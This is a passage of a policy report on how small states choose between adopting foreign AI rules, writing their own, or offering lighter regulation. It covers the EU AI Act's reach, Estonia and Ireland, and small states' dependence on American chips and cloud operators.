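# How small states choose between AI rule-taking, rule-making and regulatory arbitrage

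## Small states and the three choices before them

Small states are countries with small populations and small markets. Their governments face the same questions about artificial intelligence (AI) as other governments, such as whether a bank may let software refuse a loan, whether the police may match faces from street cameras, and what a chatbot may say to a child. But nearly all the products involved come from abroad. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 experts, reported that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. American sites also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, the groups of linked machines that train and run such models, while Chinese sites held 15%. The panel concluded that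 most countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

A small state can adopt AI rules that others wrote, write rules that others follow, or offer lighter rules than its neighbours in the hope of attracting business. Most small states mix these approaches, and many put off choosing.

### Who counts as small

The World Bank's population limit for small states, 1.5 million, is the lowest in common use, but the Bank does not keep to it. Its Small States Forum has 50 members, 10 of them above the limit, and the Bank's *Small States Update* (2025) announced that it would use "small states" for all 50. The Bank's *Small States and Small States Forum Members* (2024) lists both Estonia and Mauritius under the limit. The same table shows how arbitrary the limit is, since Bahrain dropped off the list and Trinidad and Tobago joined it when the Bank changed its method of estimating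 populations.

The United Nations has a much broader category. Singapore, Barbados and Cabo Verde founded the Forum of Small States in New York in 1992, and it now has 108 members, according to *Small States* by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2020) gives the forum's limit as a population "under ten million". The UN has 193 members, so most of the world's countries are small by this test.

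The National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Key Figures* put the country's population at 14,418,145 in 2026, more than nine times the Bank's limit and well over the forum's. Yet the Singapore Cooperation Programme's *"FOSS for Good" Technical Assistance Package* lists Rwanda as a member of the forum, and Rwanda worked with Singapore to compile a handbook on AI for the other members. Singapore is also far too populous for the Bank's list, and it is rich enough that a foreign company would lose more by leaving it than by leaving Rwanda. Population is only a stand-in for what matters in AI policy, which is how much a foreign firm would lose by leaving. A looser sense of "small", with the forum's membership as a rough guide, suits the subject better than either population limit.

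The Cayman Islands and Anguilla, which often come up in this debate, are British overseas territories in the Caribbean, not states. They pass their own domestic laws, but the United Kingdom is responsible for their foreign relations and neither has a seat at the UN. They belong in the discussion because a company can choose a territory as its legal home as easily as it can choose a country.

### Rule-taking, rule-making and regulatory arbitrage

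Rule-taking means adopting or complying with AI rules that the state had little or no part in writing. Tamsin Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI work in the Cayman Islands' digital strategy, complained in *When the framework doesn't fit* (2026) that small jurisdictions must follow rules "we had no hand in writing".

Copying a law is different from being bound by one. The European Union (EU) AI Act binds Estonia as a member state, and the Estonian parliament cannot repeal it. If Mauritius copied the Act, its parliament could change the copy the following year. However, Estonia is only partly a rule-taker because it has a seat in the institutions that amend the Act, while Mauritius has none. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, points out that Ireland, also a member state, used a treaty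 protocol to stay out of parts of the Act.

A country can also have no AI law while its companies follow a foreign one. The EU's AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the European market, wherever they are based, and systems whose output people use inside the EU. A software exporter in Mauritius may therefore have to comply even if the Mauritian government does nothing.

Rule-making means writing rules, standards or tests that other states or foreign firms come to follow. A government that hosts a summit or publishes a declaration has made a rule only if somebody abroad then behaves differently, for example if a regulator accepts its test or a company changes a product to pass it. IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which Singapore and Rwanda compiled, is an example of convening rather than rule-making. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital industries, presented it as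 a collection of members' experiences and a "seed" for discussion, with no obligations attached. Because the handbook contains nothing to comply with, it is weak evidence for the RSIS commentary's claim that Singapore is a "norm-setter". The commentary also cites AI Verify, Singapore's toolkit for testing AI systems, which supports the claim only to the extent that foreign firms and regulators rely on it.

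In regulatory arbitrage, a firm moves an activity, or its legal home, to a place with lighter rules to escape stricter ones. A jurisdiction that deliberately attracts AI activity by offering lighter rules, or by enforcing its rules weakly, is an AI haven. A firm may move to a country that never tried to attract it, and a government may advertise its light regulation for years without attracting any firms.

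The firm's motive matters too. Google, Meta and Microsoft do AI research in Dublin, which RSIS attributes to Ireland's low taxes, capital, talent and friendliness to business. The AI Act applies in Ireland, so they avoid almost no AI rules by locating there, even if it lowers their tax bills.

It is hardest to distinguish a state that has no AI rules on purpose from one that has none because nobody is available to write them. A lack of AI laws proves little about intent because it is so common. According to the United Nations panel, fewer than a third of developing countries have even a national AI strategy. Better evidence of purpose would be a law that exempts AI companies from duties that other companies bear, an official campaign that advertises the absence of rules, or a regulator that has the staff to act but has orders not to. Another test is whether the government would legislate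 if someone else paid for the lawyers and engineers. Deasey-Weinstein's answer for the Cayman Islands is clear enough: "We are not asking for a lower standard". A company looking for a loophole may not care at first why it exists, but it should care later, because an understaffed government may close the loophole as soon as it gets help, while a haven has an income to protect by keeping it open.

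### What the three large regimes require

The EU has the most detailed regime. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*). It bans a few uses, including social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. It imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, including risk management, data controls, human oversight, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines, and most other systems face no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products, with extra safety duties for those that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train. The bans and the duties on general-purpose models already apply, but the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for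 stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside products that EU law already regulates. The European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to the delay on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). A small state that had copied the Act with its original timetable would now be enforcing duties that the EU has put off.

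The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. President Biden's 2023 executive order gave federal bodies more than a hundred tasks, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Individual states have written their own laws. The White House wants to stop them, and Colorado's law has ended up in court, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer from October 2026. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, found dozens of bills in the two chambers in September, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state laws for three years. None of these proposals has become law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections,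 though a federal standard has become possible. Small states therefore have little American federal AI law to copy. Washington's influence abroad comes mostly through other tools, such as export licences for advanced American chips.

China regulates AI one use at a time. Chun and colleagues list binding rules on recommendation algorithms (in effect from March 2022), deepfakes (issued by ministries in November 2022) and generative AI (from August 2023). Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. Officials, academics, companies and think tanks all contribute to the drafting, so it is less centralised than it looks from outside. Local authorities also have considerable freedom to promote their own industries. As of October 2024, the State Council had announced work towards a single national AI law, but the outcome was uncertain. China has also begun to build institutions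 that other governments can join. Its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*).

Of the three, only the EU has a single general law that another legislature could adopt more or less whole. This is one reason discussions of small states and AI law so often turn to the "Brussels Effect", the spread of EU rules abroad.

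### What small states can bargain with

A small state has six things, of very different value, that AI companies or larger governments might want: its market, territory, energy, legal reputation, speed and vote.

A small state's domestic market is usually its weakest source of influence. When Singapore asked the forum's members what held them back, they named small domestic markets, along with shortages of money, data and expertise. A small market gives a country neither economies of scale nor much say, and a company that dislikes the country's rules loses little by leaving. The exception is a small market within a larger one. Estonia's customers alone would not persuade a foreign developer to redesign a product, but Estonia is part of the EU market.

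Territory and energy are more substantial assets, since data centres need land and a great deal of power. Singapore has over 70 data centres and more than 25 undersea cables, according to RSIS, and Amazon's cloud business is investing a further S$12 billion there by 2028. RSIS argues that such deep involvement gives a larger power more to lose by bullying the host. That may be right, but few small states have nearly as many cables and data centres. The United Nations panel adds that private investors look for reliable electricity, suitable sites and clear law on copyright in training data before they build. A country short of electricity has little to offer them, however light its AI rules are.

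Legal reputation is an asset for places whose courts and regulators foreigners already trust. The Cayman Islands process globally important financial transactions, and their financial regulator has long experience of risk-based supervision. Estonia is known for digital government. Singapore hosts both American and Chinese technology firms and presents itself as neutral ground. A state can use such a reputation to attract business or to get its rules taken seriously abroad. Becoming an AI haven puts that reputation at risk, because offering weak enforcement conflicts with being known for careful supervision.

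Small states may also be able to regulate faster. Deasey-Weinstein writes that in Cayman, with 89,000 people, every relevant decision-maker fits in one room and the government can test an approach and revise it within months. The contrast with Europe is fair, since the EU set aside roughly €1 billion to implement the AI Act, yet many member states missed the deadline to appoint authorities and only 8 of 27 had named a single point of contact. But Deasey-Weinstein is arguing for a cause, and the plan to give AI duties to Cayman's existing financial regulator and ombudsman is quicker to announce than to carry out. A small civil service can agree on a rule quickly and still lack the staff to enforce it.

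That shortage of people is the most serious gap because it weakens all three choices. A state without engineers cannot tell whether a foreign rule suits it, write a test that others would trust, or check what companies attracted by light rules are doing. Larger countries have the problem too, and the United Nations panel found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up. Small states also have less protection when a stronger power pressures them, as Qatar learned in the blockade of 2017 and Lithuania in its dispute with China in 2022.

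### Votes, and the 118 absent countries

Small states have enough votes to shape decisions at the UN. In 2023, 55 members of the Forum of Small States formed a group to push compromise positions in the negotiations on the Pact for the Future, a broad UN agreement. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over the objections of the United States and the EU, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). If all 108 forum members voted together, they could pass any such text on their own, but in practice they are divided, and 17 of them belong to the EU. Passing one would also have limited effect, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. The draft backs the UN as a meeting place for talks on civilian AI, but most of the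 world's leading AI developers are based in the United States, which opposed it.

Small states have often been entirely absent from AI governance initiatives outside the UN. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body of experts, is usually cited as evidence. It found that 118 countries were party to none of seven non-UN initiatives: the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and of the G20, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, the Bletchley and Seoul declarations from the AI safety summits, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention. The 118 were made up of 48 of the 54 African countries, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one in Eastern Europe and none in the Western group.

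The figure counts countries of every size, not only small states. The choice of initiatives also determines part of the result, because only G7 members could be party to the G7 statement, and the seven countries that were party to every initiative are the G7 members. The count leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the General Assembly's own resolutions. A country also counts as a party if it signed a declaration at a summit, whether or not it helped draft the text.

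The UN does not appear to have updated the count of 118, which its scientific panel repeated in July 2026, crediting the UN's trade and development agency. Meanwhile, the institutions have changed. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which all 193 member states were invited in Geneva that summer. The scientific panel has members from Cabo Verde, Latvia, Singapore and Saint Kitts and Nevis, though they serve as individuals. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) records that governments outside the main AI powers were still asking for a greater role in shaping the rules at the General Assembly in September 2026.

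## Rule-taking from the European Union

EU law on AI binds the 27 member states by treaty, but it also influences countries that have no legal obligation to follow it. Anu Bradford (2012) named this influence in *The Brussels Effect*. In its de facto form, companies change their products everywhere to keep selling in Europe, and in its de jure form, foreign governments write EU-style rules into their own law. The de facto form can lead to the de jure form, because companies that already follow EU rules have a reason to lobby their home governments to adopt them.

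A small state gets the de facto effect without having to pass or enforce a law, but has no say in it. For the de jure effect, it has to pass a law and then provide officials to enforce it.

### Five conditions, tested on AI

In *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) named five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet all at once to have this influence: a large consumer market, the capacity to regulate, the will to write strict rules, regulatory targets that cannot move away, and products that companies cannot cheaply split into a strict version and a lax one. In her view, only the EU met all of them.

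The EU has 450 million consumers, according to Christoph's *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), and the large AI companies are staying in its market. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data to comply with the Act, Microsoft is changing its internal governance, and Google and Meta promised in July to adopt tools for watermarking AI output. The law firm Slaughter and May still expects, in *The EU AI Act* (2026), that some providers could delay features or whole products for European customers.

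The EU's regulatory capacity looks weaker than it once did. When the AI Act was still a proposal, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) counted the EU's ability to write workable rules among its strengths. By March 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, described delays in appointing national authorities and publishing the technical standards companies need for high-risk systems. Slaughter and May still could not find those standards in September.

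The EU's rules are strict compared with other countries'. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU with 19 other jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, and finds that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. But the EU could lose this lead. Slaughter and May point out that many in the industry now want independent testing before release, which would go further than the Act, which mostly leaves developers to test their own systems. If the United States made independent testing compulsory, companies would probably build their most capable models to the American standard.

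The condition about targets depends on whether a rule applies to consumers or capital. A bank can move its trading desk to escape a rule, but European consumers stay in Europe, and anyone who sells to them has to meet the rules there. AI has targets of both kinds. A hospital in Lyon will stay where it is, whereas a research team can leave within months. The Act deals with this by regulating AI that is sold in Europe, wherever it was developed. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a product reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A developer that moved its laboratory from Dublin to the Caribbean would therefore escape very little if it went on selling in Europe.

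Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that AI will repeat the history of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that companies such as Apple and Google came to apply worldwide. The risks of AI are much less certain than the familiar harm that privacy law dealt with, and Crum finds the Act procedural and open-ended, so he expects other regulators to borrow from it selectively and the EU to borrow from them in turn. He also argues that AI companies need regulation more than earlier technology firms did, because customers will not trust their products without it. That point seems to support Bradford's side more than his, because if buyers everywhere want proof that a system is safe, a company has a reason to sell the European version everywhere.

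The last condition, non-divisibility, is the one people argue about most, and the argument depends on what the Act actually demands of companies abroad.

### How the Act reaches a firm outside Europe

Under Article 2 of the EU AI Act, whether the Act applies to a company depends much less on where the company is based than on where its AI system or the system's output ends up.

A company first needs to know whether it has an AI system at all. Slaughter and May considers that anything built on a large language model almost certainly counts, while the status of older statistical software is unclear. The company then checks whether the system is exempt. The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, systems that exist solely for scientific research, and free open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency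 rules.

If no exemption applies, the firm checks whether it has a link to the EU. The Act covers a "provider", roughly a company that develops a system and offers it under its own name, if it puts the system on the EU market. If the system's output is used in the EU, the Act covers both its provider and its "deployers", the organisations that use the system in their work. Finally, the firm checks its system's risk category, because some systems within the Act's scope carry almost no duties, while a recruitment tool will have to meet the full high-risk duties.

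Unusually, the AI Act can apply to a system outside the EU if its output is used in the EU. *Recital 22*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that this prevents companies from avoiding the law by running systems abroad. Without the rule, an EU company could send data lawfully collected in Europe to a foreign contractor and get back the results of a high-risk system that never entered the EU.

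Two hypothetical companies in Mauritius illustrate when the EU AI Act applies to companies outside the EU. One screens job applications for an employer in Paris. Its software runs in Mauritius and it has never sold a copy in Europe, but the Act applies because the employer uses its shortlists to choose whom to interview. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the Act. The other company sells credit-scoring software to banks in Kenya and Madagascar, which use the scores on their own customers. Credit scoring can also be a high-risk use, but the Act does not apply to this company because nobody in the EU uses the output.

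Suppose that a Kenyan bank emails one of those scores to an investor in Frankfurt. Article 2 covers output that "is used" in the EU, while the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) called the difference material. The Mauritian company might be within scope on the article's wording alone, but would not be on the recital's. Recitals help to interpret a law but do not have the force of its articles. The Commission has since written, in guidelines on the transparency duties, that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not by itself trigger those duties. Slaughter and May welcome this but complain that it is unclear what a provider must do to benefit from it, since other Commission guidance suggests that a ban in the terms of use may not be enough.

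A large company can pay lawyers to manage that uncertainty, but a small exporter may find it harder. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Those costs help explain why some firms will look for ways around the Act, while maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue discourage open defiance. A Mauritian firm with no assets in Europe is more likely to face commercial pressure, because the employer in Paris has its own legal position to protect and can take its business elsewhere.

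### Whether the model travels or only the paperwork

Bradford gives several reasons why a company that complies with European rules might sell the same version everywhere. It may have no legal choice, as with a global merger, which cannot go ahead in some countries and not in others. Its technology may be hard to separate by market, or two production lines may cost more than one. It may also not want to tell customers elsewhere that they deserve less protection than Europeans.

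Schwab and colleagues place Joel Christoph on one side of the dispute over AI. He argues that AI is easier to divide by market than data protection was. The GDPR made companies rebuild the systems that store and process data, and after that it made no economic sense to run a weaker parallel system for other countries. An AI company can leave its trained model unchanged and vary only the documents around it, such as risk assessments and disclosures, giving European customers the full set and everyone else the minimum. Running two tiers costs little because the expensive part, the model, is already built. Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself.

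Schwab and colleagues credit Iradukunda with an opposing argument about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. The argument is that the code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model throughout and making a different model for each market would be too expensive.

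These positions are closer than they look, since Christoph's exception covers most of what Iradukunda discusses. The best evidence so far comes from a different part of the Act, the duty to mark AI-generated content. In August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that future models would watermark their text. As Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains, a model often has several equally good candidates for the next word and picks between them at random. The watermark replaces the random number used for that choice with one derived from a secret key and the preceding words. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can check a long enough passage for it.

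Anthropic watermarks Claude's text to comply with the EU's AI Act and applies the watermark worldwide. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the watermarked models and confirms that the mark also appears when customers use them through other companies' cloud services. Someone in Rwanda who asks Claude for a letter therefore gets text marked to a European standard that Rwanda had no part in setting.

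This de facto effect is real but may not last. Anthropic says it launched globally because it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region, and that it will keep evaluating other approaches. Slaughter and May suspect that computing costs played a part, because serving a different model in each region takes a lot of computing power. A cheaper method could let Anthropic vary the product by region again, and no government outside the EU could use the Act to object. Also, not everyone who receives marked text can check it, because Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for eligible organisations, including regulators, news media and researchers.

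Compliance documents can also help regulators outside the EU, if companies publish them. A public summary of training data is as useful to an official in Kigali as to one in Berlin, but a confidential report to the EU's AI Office helps neither. Christoph's article is mostly about this problem. He describes a compliance team that must choose between preparing a package for Europe alone and one that regulators elsewhere can read. He wants the AI Office to require a standard summary stating which version of a model the evaluators tested, what access they had and which methods they used. He thinks the idea best suits countries that import AI. A regulator with no engineers of its own could at least compare two summaries in the same format.

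Among narrower products, Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect for medical devices, some software for managing workers and some legal technology, where developers would otherwise have to split a product early and maintain two versions. They thought it less likely for credit-scoring systems and various government applications, because those markets are more regional. If they are right, a small state can rely on the market least for automated loan refusals and official decisions about its own citizens, and will need its own rules for those.

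### Estonia, a rule-taker with a vote

Estonia had plans for AI law before the EU did. From 2017 its officials discussed a "kratt law", named after a creature of Estonian folklore that does its master's work. The law was meant to settle who pays when an autonomous system causes damage. In 2019 a government expert group concluded that the country did not need to change the foundations of its legal system for AI, and the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act superseded Estonia's ideas for narrower rules. The Act, however, does not decide who owes compensation to an injured person. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. A revised EU directive on defective products covers software, and member states must have it in national law by 9 December 2026. For other kinds of claim, Estonian courts apply ordinary Estonian law.

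Estonia helps write the EU's rules in return for taking them. It has about 1.4 million people, or 0.3% of the EU's population. When national ministers vote in the Council on a Commission proposal such as the AI Act, the proposal needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Estonia can supply one of the 15 governments and 0.3 of the 65 percentage points. In the count of governments, it has nearly 4% of the votes, about 12 times its share of the population.

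Blocking a proposal is easier than passing one. Thirteen governments can do it by withholding support, however small their countries are, and four can do it if their countries hold more than 35% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's people, but they cannot block a proposal without a fourth government. Any fourth government is enough, including Estonia's. The 17 EU members of the Forum of Small States could stop any amendment to the AI Act if they voted together, but they could not pass one because they fall far short of 65% of the population. The European Parliament must also agree to any amendment, and Estonia has 7 of its 720 seats.

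Formal votes show only part of a small member's influence, since governments do most of the work on a text beforehand. For example, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, on 19 November 2025. Within about two weeks, Estonia's justice and digital ministry was asking the public for comments, according to The Baltic Times' *Ministry calls for feedback on EU digital omnibus* (2025). The government approved its position on 12 February 2026 and sent it to parliament in a letter from the Government Office (Riigikantselei), *Eesti seisukohad EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamise koondpaketi kohta (Omnibus VII)* (2026). Its first point was support for simplifying the EU's digital rules.

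Later that month Estonia was one of 21 governments that sent written comments on a compromise text, collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final amendment went in the direction Estonia wanted, though with so many governments involved it is hard to say how much Estonia contributed. Finland, another small member, did worse on one point. It warned that adding new prohibited practices would complicate and delay the amendment, but the final version added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. Mauritius could have sent Brussels the same objection, but as a non-member it has no vote in the Council.

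Member states do most of the enforcement, while the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. In Estonia, the body with the closest experience is the Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority, which already supervises product safety. *Building a centralised national AI authority*, from the European policy institute interface, found that only 9 of the 27 member states had officially designated their authorities by early 2026, with 10 more in the process. Poland has chosen to create a new central commission. A country of Estonia's size has fewer specialists to share among several regulators, which strengthens the case for extending an existing body, but either kind of authority needs staff who can inspect AI systems. The postponement gives Estonia until December 2027 to find them for most high-risk uses, but it does not cover the bans or the transparency duties, for which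 enforcement powers began in August 2026.

Some of Estonia's best-known AI work falls outside the EU AI Act, which does not cover systems used only for national security. RSIS describes, for example, how the country has built AI into its cyber defences.

### Ireland's narrow opt-out

The European Commission's *Recital 40* lists the provisions of the Act that do not bind Ireland, and all of them concern policing and criminal justice. They are the ban on predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime, the ban on using biometric data to sort people by sensitive traits such as race (only where police or criminal courts do it), the limits on police use of live facial recognition in public places, and a rule on searching recorded footage for a suspect's face. This list supports a much smaller claim than that of RSIS, which says Ireland "exercised" a treaty protocol to opt out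 of part of the Act and preserve its regulatory autonomy.

Ireland's AI Act exemption covers only the state's own handling of personal data in police and judicial cooperation, and only where Ireland is outside the EU rules that govern that cooperation. Ireland probably did not exercise an opt-out to get it. Ireland's protocol generally lets the country decide case by case whether to join EU measures in this field, as William Fry's *Ireland's AI Act exemptions* explains, but the Act's recital on the exemption relies on an article that applies automatically. The European Commission's *Recital 41* describes a nearly identical exemption for Denmark under its own protocol.

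Companies in Ireland face the same EU AI Act as companies in Estonia, so an employer in Cork gets no exemption for its recruitment software. On 19 June 2026 the Irish government published a bill that aims to give the Act "full effect" in national law, according to *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a digest for the Irish parliament. Depending on Irish law, Ireland's police may have more freedom to use facial recognition than Estonia's, which matters for civil liberties but has little to do with attracting business.

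### Should a state outside the EU copy the Act?

Evidence of a small state outside the EU copying the AI Act is hard to find. In September 2026, Slaughter and May looked for laws that resemble the Act and named South Korea's 2024 framework law and a Brazilian bill, both of which sort AI uses by risk and require transparency. It also found related laws in some American states. Neither South Korea, with about 50 million people, nor Brazil, with more than 200 million, is small. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are a separate case because their agreement with the EU requires them to adopt single-market law. They have no vote on that law, which makes them purer rule-takers than Estonia.

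Schwab and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, so governments have adopted much of the EU's vocabulary without giving most of it legal force.

The usual arguments for copying the AI Act are market access, a ready-made text and credibility. Market access is the weakest of them, although it was a stronger reason to copy the GDPR. Countries that matched the EU's privacy standards could hope for a formal decision letting personal data flow to them freely, which would benefit all their companies. The AI Act offers no equivalent. A Mauritian company that screens job applicants for a Paris employer has the same duties under the Act whether or not Mauritius has an AI law, and a Mauritian certificate would have no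 legal force in France unless the EU agreed to recognise it. A local copy might help exporters a little by getting them used to the requirements, but they could learn those from the EU law itself.

A better argument for copying EU law is that the text is ready-made. Bradford notes that EU laws tend to be precise and detailed and exist in many languages, so a country with few specialists can "outsource their regulatory pursuits to a more resourceful and experienced agency". But the AI Act is unfinished. Slaughter and May found the definition of an "AI system" still unclear two years after the Act came into force, and the guidelines on high-risk systems were still in draft. The amended Article 2 requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where some high-risk duties overlap with product-safety law and can be limited. A state that copied the text would also copy these open questions, but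 would not have the Commission, standards bodies and courts that are supposed to answer them.

Adopting a respected law can give a small state credibility with foreign clients, particularly if its economy relies on its legal reputation. But that credibility depends on enforcement. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) proposes a sensible test: whether people can tell when AI is being used on them, challenge a harmful result and hold somebody to account. A country that passed the whole Act but hired nobody to enforce it would fail. Many of the rules would also apply to nobody, since the heaviest duties fall on developers and a small state may have hardly any. The Cayman official who objects to exporting the Act to small jurisdictions makes a related complaint.

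Foreign developers would be the main targets of a copied law, and their reaction depends on how closely it matches the EU's rules. If the match is exact, a company that already complies in Europe has little extra to do. If the country adds its own registration system, or keeps a rule that the EU has dropped, the company faces extra costs that it can avoid by leaving a market of a million people. To keep those costs low, the state has to follow each European amendment, which leaves it little freedom to change the law itself. Local firms would pay to comply with European rules even if they sell only at home.

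States that hope to join the EU must eventually adopt its law, so they can choose only when to do so. Other states have little to lose by waiting. The high-risk duties are the most expensive part of the AI Act, and nobody has had to enforce them yet. Estonia will have to from December 2027, and other small states will then be able to see how many people enforcement takes.

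## Dependence on American and Chinese chips, clouds and models

A government that ignores the EU's AI Act may still take AI rules from abroad. If its data centres use American chips, its ministries rent computing power from a foreign cloud company and its schools use a foreign chatbot, then export licences, cloud contracts and developers' terms of use determine much of what it can do with AI. The state had little or no part in writing these rules, its parliament does not pass them, and the supplier or the supplier's government can change them quickly. In 2025 the United States announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and abandoned it within four months, whereas the EU took more than three years to turn the AI Act from a proposal into law.

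### How a foreign government reaches a data centre

Governments claim authority over data centres on the basis of territory, nationality or exported goods. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, describe territory as the usual basis. A state may regulate what happens inside its borders or has substantial effects there, so the host country has the most obvious claim. Under the nationality principle, a state may also regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, which gives a claim to the home country of the company that runs the data centre or its cloud service. Export controls attach to the goods, so the exporting state's conditions on a chip still apply after the chip changes hands abroad.

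Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in Kigali on Nvidia chips and rents part of it to a Chinese firm. Rwanda can inspect and tax the building and apply its privacy law to the data inside. The US government can order the company to hand over customer records, because the 2018 CLOUD Act covers data that American providers hold abroad. It can also require a licence before more chips go to the site. If the operator were Chinese, the Chinese government would have a similar claim to the records, since China's laws also compel its companies to cooperate wherever the data is.

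A legal claim does not always give control. As Richardson and colleagues point out, the result depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the governments. A Rwandan court could forbid the operator to release the records, and the company would then have to break one country's law or the other's. Most of its business and its executives would be in the United States, so it would probably obey American law.

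Export controls reach furthest because they apply regardless of who owns or runs the data centre. American law also covers many chips that factories in other countries make with American technology, so a buyer cannot avoid the controls by ordering from Taiwan. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the newest controls also apply to a chip built into a foreign-made server, however small its share of the finished machine.

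### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

To find out how often the operator's nationality gives a foreign government a claim, Richardson and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, in 2024 whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or national clouds. Where the tool found nothing clear, they searched by hand. They took no data from the AI's summaries and checked every entry against news reports, government announcements or industry sources. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

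A company counts as an operator if it runs the site or provides cloud services, but not if it only supplies money or hardware. Investment value stands in for computing power because few projects publish how many chips they have. The shares below are rounded.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
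| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than one in five projects, but theirs are the larger ones. The Chinese figures include data centres inside China. Outside China, Chinese companies operate 6% of the projects and 1% of the value. One of the paper's headline results, that foreign companies operate about 53% of the investment, counts Chinese companies in China as foreign. Without them, the share is about 49%.

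The unidentified operators matter more, because the American share would be 84% if they were all American and still 48% if they were all local. Among projects with a known operator, American companies have about 75% of the value. The American share could also be lower than estimated because China publishes little about its supercomputers and some of the planned projects may never open. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before two years of very fast building.

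The figures are a poor guide to any single small state, because 775 projects across 123 countries average about six per country, and one large contract can determine the national percentage. The paper's broadest estimate is even rougher. It combines the 48% with another firm's estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, which implies that Washington could have a legal claim on 76% of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

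Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify. Missing data on operators affects this finding much less. A government that insists on a local operator can keep foreign cloud companies out of its data centre, but American export law still applies to the chips.

### American chip controls, from three tiers to five countries

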